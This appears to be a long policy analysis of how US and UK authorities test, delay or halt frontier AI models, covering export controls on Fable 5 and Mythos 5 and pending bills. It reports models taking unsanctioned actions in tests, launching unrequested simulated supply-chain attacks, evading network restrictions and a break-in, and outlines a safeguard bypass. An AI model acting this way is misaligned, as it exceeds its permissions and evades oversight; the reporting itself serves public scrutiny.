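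The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from reading a licence requirement into the order; another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The administration relied on one of those laws later that month when it used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline.

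The classified test covers only cyber capabilities. If a developer could not rule out that its model had reached a biology threshold, or could not verify the model's alignment, the framework would not apply unless the model also had unusually strong hacking abilities. CAISI's agreements fill part of this gap because they also cover biological and chemical risks.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished the framework in August. It was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called the result a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

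### What the testers found and what followed

UK AISI's results on Mythos 5 came after Anthropic had released the model. In late July, the institute recorded unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its test runs, and Mythos 5 took nearly all of those actions. Anthropic counted the problem among that summer's incidents but kept Mythos 5 available. The test therefore did not limit access to the model, but it did contribute to a public record that officials could use.

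UK AISI tested Astra before customers had access to it. The institute ran the model in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. Without being asked to, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI published these figures on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, and The Next Web reported them in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

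Outside testers can add this kind of evidence. In OpenAI's own simulation of coding work, Astra had received about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as Sol, but in the British test Astra completed a forbidden attack more than four times as often. The results are compatible because the tasks were different and completing an attack depends on skill as well as inclination, so Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded.

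It is unclear whether UK AISI would have used a veto. The attacks were simulated, and ordinary customers got a version with the classifiers on. A cautious official could have asked for a delay until OpenAI explained the difference between the two results, while another could reasonably have accepted the classifiers as adequate. Because UK AISI had no veto, nobody had to choose between these responses or defend the choice in public.

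Access has worked better for getting particular flaws fixed. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent that together let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, in an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI found the flaws after the product's release, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The company had good reason to want that repair, and it took little work. Making Astra less willing to attack the wrong targets could have required more training and a later launch, and a testing body's suggestion has much less influence when following it takes that much work or delay.

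### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised Parliament

On 13 October, OpenAI and Anthropic told a House of Commons committee how they would respond to an official warning about a model. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's policy head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would look into the warning at once. If OpenAI controlled the model, it could then pause its deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith went further, promising to withdraw a model if there were convincing evidence, TVN24 reported.

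Both answers put the burden of proof on the government. Larch's inconclusive trial would not count as convincing evidence of danger, so Anthropic's promise would not apply. The promise also would not apply to a model whose alignment nobody could verify, unless somebody observed the model misbehaving. The companies would also judge for themselves whether the evidence was convincing.

OpenAI had used a lower standard for itself a few weeks earlier, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Duff Gordon told the committee that the model "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. OpenAI stopped because the evidence of safety was too weak, without any agency having to prove anything. Neither company offered to let UK AISI stop a model on those grounds.

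Both representatives said that at least some rules should be mandatory. Google DeepMind's representative would not endorse mandatory rules and preferred to work on standards, while Meta's representative pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators, Infobae reported. The voluntary system therefore depends most on Google DeepMind and Meta, the companies least willing to replace it. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, confirmed to MPs that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

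### Would a veto damage the access?

Supporters of the agreements can point to their speed. CAISI added three of the world's largest AI developers in one day, while bills to make testing mandatory were still before Congress in November. Agreements are also easier to adapt when a new kind of test becomes useful.

A stronger argument against a veto is that companies are more open with testers who can't punish them. An engineer takes a risk by handing over a model without safeguards and describing what went wrong in training if the same office can then block the product. Merrell's silence about thalidomide's nerve damage supports this worry, because the company withheld the information from a reviewer who could refuse the drug. But Congress responded by requiring more data from companies, and it left the FDA's veto in place.

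Government testers may also know things that private testers don't. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory reviews, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That is a good argument for official testers, but it doesn't show that their access should be voluntary.

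The parliamentary committee proposed separating testing from enforcement. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would have the power to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Engineers might still be guarded with testers, because the institute would pass its findings to the regulator. But the committee also wants a statutory right of access to models, which would give them less choice about cooperating.

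On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to UK AISI first, which showed the weakness of voluntary access. The institute had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Pressure from Washington is a better-supported explanation than retaliation for the embarrassing results about Mythos 5 that the institute had published four weeks earlier. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before the British did.

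UK AISI regained at least some access in October, when it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he was confident the institute would be able to test the latest generation, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

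The June order also makes access subject to nondisclosure requirements, and the cyber test itself is classified. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a browser would help attackers. But officials could publish that a model did badly without revealing the method. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

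Silence also makes it easier to mistake testing for approval. After an Anthropic expert warned of catastrophe in September, the British government answered that UK AISI had tested Astra "before public release" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The statement was true, but it gave no result, and a listener would naturally assume that the model had passed. De Zoete later said that the institute doesn't certify models, so Astra could not have passed or failed.

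### What makes a request hard to refuse

The US government has slowed model releases without having the power to veto them. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI complied. Agencies did not finish the executive order's framework until August, so at the time of the request no final procedure set out who should approve the partners or how long the limit could last. Anthropic had complied with a similar request about Mythos in the spring.

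Both companies may have agreed with the government. A developer worried about its model's hacking ability might welcome an official reason to start small, especially if its rivals get the same request. But a company that disagreed would also have to consider what else the government could do to it. If waiting a month would cost $300 million, and refusing would bring a 5% chance of an order costing $10 billion, the expected cost of refusing is $500 million. The developer would therefore wait, even if it thought a court would eventually cancel the order.

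That chance is real, as the June export controls showed. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and the company sued. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving officials a say in who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

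Britain has much less to threaten these companies with. In September they had to choose between withholding their models from UK AISI, as the White House wanted, and risking its displeasure, according to Politico reporting relayed by enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic appears to have followed the American request, although neither government had a formal veto. In early December Prime Minister Andy Burnham again asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but he announced no power to stop a model.

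Informal pressure can work as well as formal authority, but it is harder to challenge. In the 1950s a commission in Rhode Island sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but police officers visited afterwards to ask what the distributors had done, and a large distributor stopped selling the listed titles. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the US Supreme Court held that this was censorship without the safeguards of a formal ban. American courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech, so a developer could not be sure of winning on the same grounds.

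A developer that complies with a request has little reason to sue. Under a statutory hold, officials would normally have to give reasons and meet a standard of evidence, and the developer could appeal. When OpenAI voluntarily limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners for 30 days, the government did not have to show that it understood the model's risks or that the limit would reduce them.

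## The 2026 US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government went beyond requests and barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic then took both offline for everyone. The government acted under export law three days after the models' release, on evidence that Anthropic disputed.

### From the launch to the letter

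Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the general public with filters that block most cyber work. Those filters were the main barrier between the public and hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

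US officials could examine Fable 5 before its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent weeks attacking the model's safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government knew the launch date and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

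Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained. That spring the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

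Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials.

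The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic kept them online.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by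 about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for all users.

### What the Amazon report showed

The bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The dispute is about how much this matters.

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, who publicly gave the administration's account, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that Mythos had set a bar that other models did not surpass, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. On this view, the government had found a way around the safeguards on an exceptionally dangerous ability.

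Anthropic answered that the hole did not lead to that ability. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could also write the same demonstration.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (Spencer Fane, 2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The law firm Spencer Fane represented a company suing over the order, so it has an interest in the matter.

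Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers nothing new, but they don't rule out someone pushing the same method further. Anthropic responds that its filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin. Suppose a filter blocks 100 kinds of request, of which 80 are harmless and 20 dangerous. A trick that unlocks one of the harmless 80 proves that the filter is imperfect, but it is little evidence about the dangerous 20. An official who didn't know which kind the trick had unlocked had reason to worry, though she might have found out through more testing before signing the order.

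Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. A weakness in the original safeguards had prompted the order, but Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, which is also part of Commerce, tested both those safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

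Outsiders can't resolve this because the government has not published its evaluation. They know the Amazon report mainly through Anthropic and the people Anthropic showed it to. In August the campaign group Protect Democracy asked Commerce for records on its oversight of frontier models (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). On 1 September it sued Commerce and other agencies to get them.

### How the controls ended

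By 16 June, talks in Washington had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. A halt with that condition could have lasted for decades, as California's ban on new nuclear plants has.

The terms became easier to meet over the next two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick while Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic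 World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is odd because the administration's executive order, signed four weeks earlier, disclaimed any licensing requirement.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he gave no criteria for doing so and no way to appeal.

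Anthropic published more detail about its side. It promised officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and it offered staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless coding requests, so if Anthropic is right about the original flaw, the filter made Fable 5 less useful and hardly any safer. The early access may be more useful to the government than the filter.

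### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce's legal theory probably has four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require licences for exports of sensitive civilian technology.
2. Commerce can impose that requirement on a single company, at once and in private, by sending an "is informed" letter.
3. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.
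4. Letting somebody use a model over the internet releases its technology to them.

Commerce has fairly regularly used "is informed" letters to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve an accountant in Toronto. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

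Lutnick also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked him whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that they said the statute required. Their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo, contains twelve questions, including what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. Kessler answered a small part of this when he testified in July. He said there had been no interagency review because an "is informed" letter doesn't need the sign-offs from other departments that a licence application does.

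The claim that using a model releases its technology is the weakest step in the argument. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department's export bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

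Commerce could respond that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on a huge number of its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a conversation one.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework "facially plausible". The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify. The essay argues, however, that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled items that the models' answers would help someone build.

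The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Rozenshtein also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He had found a theory that might justify controlling some of a model's answers, but he thought Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's guardrails were inadequate to extend it to every answer. The two sides disputed whether they were.

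Recent history doesn't help Commerce's case either. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein infers that members thought existing law did not cover such use. That is fair but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power they believe exists. The Biden administration had also put the weights of advanced models on the export control list, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule because it stifled innovation. The department had therefore given up the category that best fitted frontier models, though even that category covered only the weights, which ordinary users never receive.

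No court has tested the theory. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A future challenger would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because the 2018 act exempts export decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A halt of 18 days may also end before a court can rule on it.

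### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Many people suspected the order was a punishment, because another part of the government was already fighting Anthropic in court. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and had been the first frontier developer to put models on its classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

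On 27 February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | An adversary who might commit sabotage or subversion | Any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
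| Did Anthropic's restrictions on Claude qualify? | No, it was enforcing its contract in good faith | Yes, training Claude to refuse some tasks manipulates how it works, whatever the motive |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, it excluded the company over a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, two judges to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Anthropic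 had challenged the Washington ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Why the government acted

The events of 12 June suggest that a government needs more than will to stop a model. At 1 p.m. officials told Anthropic they wanted the models taken offline, but the models stayed up. After 5:21 p.m. officials had a letter backed by criminal penalties, and the models were offline within five hours. Anthropic may also have needed the afternoon to realise that the government was serious, but the most important change was that officials had claimed a legal power.

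Anthropic obeyed the letter even though its legal basis may have been weak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The company had filed for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, which made defying a national security order especially risky. It also helped the government that Fable 5 had been available to customers for only three days and they could go back to Anthropic's older models.

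Export law might be much less effective a second time. It applies to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could comply with the same letter and keep selling its model to Americans. The letter also would not stop the developer's American staff from training the model or using it internally.

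The case is better evidence that detection matters. The government let Fable 5 launch, then acted within about a day of hearing about the bypass. Officials could already have known that bypasses were possible, since Anthropic had said at launch that probably no model could be made fully resistant to them. They issued the order in response to a specific demonstration from a company they trusted, not that general admission. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a developer's published statement that it "cannot rule out" a problem will move a government to act, especially if the problem is alignment, because doubts about alignment rarely come with a demonstration.

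Better detection might have prevented the halt. If Anthropic's tests are right, a government laboratory that had spent a few days comparing Fable 5 with other models would have found that the bypass exposed nothing unusual. Officials learned of the problem by luck, from an investor in Anthropic, and acted before anyone had publicly compared the models.

The order was probably not the result of a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had punished the company for restricting Claude too much, whereas Commerce acted because it thought Fable 5's restrictions were too weak. Sacks said the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, and it was back within three weeks. The quarrel with the Pentagon had also been going on since February, so it can't explain why the order came on 12 June. The evidence for a grudge is that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that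 the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

Bad relations more plausibly explain how the government intervened. Officials who trusted Anthropic might have given it a week instead of 90 minutes. The unexpected additions to the Mythos list had probably damaged that trust at least as much as the Pentagon dispute. The same month, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. OpenAI complied, so nobody knows what the government would have done if the company had refused. Kessler hinted at the answer in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

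## What US state laws and federal bills would allow

The Commerce Department turned to export law in June partly because no American statute lets an official stop an AI model for being unsafe. Three states have passed laws on frontier models since 2025, but these mostly cover what developers must disclose. Several proposals in Congress would let federal officials halt a model. They differ most in what must happen before an official can act.

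### What the states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and, by the day they release a new model, a report summarising their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

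The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that doesn't publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. The requirement to follow the framework is the closest the law comes to controlling releases, because a developer breaks the law if it releases a kind of model that its framework rules out releasing. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small for a company earning $20 billion a year, which takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

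A developer that admits it cannot rule out a dangerous capability has done what SB 53 requires. The attorney general could penalize it for claiming confidence it didn't have, but no state official can use the admission to block or delay the model's release.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and would have let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation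 and $3 million for later ones.

The dropped ban might not have stopped many unverified models, because the attorney general would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. But it would have let a judge consider whether it was reasonable to release a model that the developer's own tests could not show to be safe.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to ML Strategies. An auditor can find that a developer ignored its own framework, but that is not the same as the power to stop a release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as statutes on transparency, audits and incident reports, which suggests that it gives no one that power either.

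### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its disclosure duties developed from a June draft that closely followed the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The new part, section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".

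The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be a year away. A court might require more, because under this reading the word "imminent" adds very little.

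The Secretary could act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time. A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

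If the developer asks for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the provisional order. The bill doesn't define this standard. In federal contracting the same phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, and in 1972 the federal appeals court in Washington compared it to the probable cause needed for an arrest. If judges applied that meaning to the bill, the government's burden would be well below the "more likely than not" standard in the Benzene decision.

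As *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, the bill would make many things reportable, including loss of control that hurts nobody. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face probably fell outside that clause. The commentary's criticism that officials could still act only on large events is a little unfair, because section 8 requires only the risk of one.

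### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill the same day, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. The other kinds, which require no harm, include interfering with a shutdown, concealing a capability from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

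All of these must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it, since the break-in began inside an internal test with an unreleased model. The government could argue that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it covers only companies that offer their technology to others, so it would be hard to apply to the unreleased model.

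The trigger may be too sensitive for models in ordinary use. A strict official might treat one of Opus 5's occasional attempts to get around network restrictions as a loss of control. The bill guards against overreaction mainly by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident.

### Review before release, and a pause

The remaining proposals would apply before any incident. Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reported that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the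 government missed its deadline. The drug law that applied to thalidomide similarly let a company proceed if the regulator missed its deadline.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block models judged unsafe and would require developers to design against catastrophic risks. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have and disagreed about who should test the models.

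A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before advanced systems could be deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented the bill as holding companies to promises they had already made, such as OpenAI's conditional promise to halt work on a Critical model.

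The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes in that term systems that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria, such as speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without authorisation. GPT-6 Astra has already broken into a widely used browser, so the permanent ban might cover models on sale today, depending on how the bill combines its criteria.

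| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Who must show what | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary needs adequate evidence | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing in the department, then federal courts in Washington |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident outside testing | The Secretary must determine that it occurred | None | Petition within 48 hours, D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
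| American AI Security Act | NSA | A planned release | The developer must submit the model and generally follow the NSA's advice | 30 days, plus 30 | Not reported |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Not settled | A model judged unsafe | Not settled | Not reported | Federal court |
| Sanders and Casar bill | A new department | Any advanced model | The developer needs approval | Until rules exist, then case by case | Not reported |

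An older proposal, the 2025 U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they comply with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would test for dangers including loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But the prohibition depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on the test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did terribly.

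### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law. The FRONTIER Act, the kill switch bill and Gottheimer's bill were in House committees. Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill in both chambers, and the three senators had not published the text of theirs by mid-September. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January must be reintroduced in the next one. Lieu wants his bill passed before that date.

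Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so they will decide which bills move in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Crowell & Moring list bills that members plan to introduce, including one by Ro Khanna that would ban models capable of self-improvement until federal guardrails exist.

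President Trump could veto any of the federal bills. In September he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

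### A model due for release in 30 days

Suppose the developer of Spruce, a hypothetical AI model, announces that it cannot rule out that Spruce has a critical hacking ability. Spruce has not harmed anyone or misbehaved, and the developer plans to release it in 30 days.

| Text | Could an official delay Spruce? | On what finding |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | No, though a release that broke the developer's own framework could lead to a fine | Not applicable |
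| SB 315 | Apparently not | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act | Perhaps | A preliminary determination that Spruce presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No covered incident has occurred |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, for up to 60 days | None needed for the review |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Depends on whether "unsafe" includes "not shown to be safe" | Not settled |
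| Sanders and Casar bill | Yes | None, because release needs approval |
| S. 2938 | Only if the developer did not cooperate with the testing programme | Non-compliance |

The FRONTIER Act is the hardest to apply. The developer's statement makes the danger foreseeable, but it doesn't show the risk is material, since it gives no estimate of how likely a billion-dollar attack is. An order based only on the statement might not survive a hearing. The Secretary would have a much better case with test results showing, for example, that Spruce had broken into several well-defended systems.

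A provisional order could still be useful if the Secretary served it the day before release, because the government would then have up to 45 days to find out more. OpenAI needed 25 days to turn its doubt about Astra's hacking ability into a finding, so 45 might be enough for Spruce. It would probably not be enough for a doubt about biology, because a proper laboratory trial takes much longer. Once the order lapsed, the Secretary could not issue another without materially different facts.

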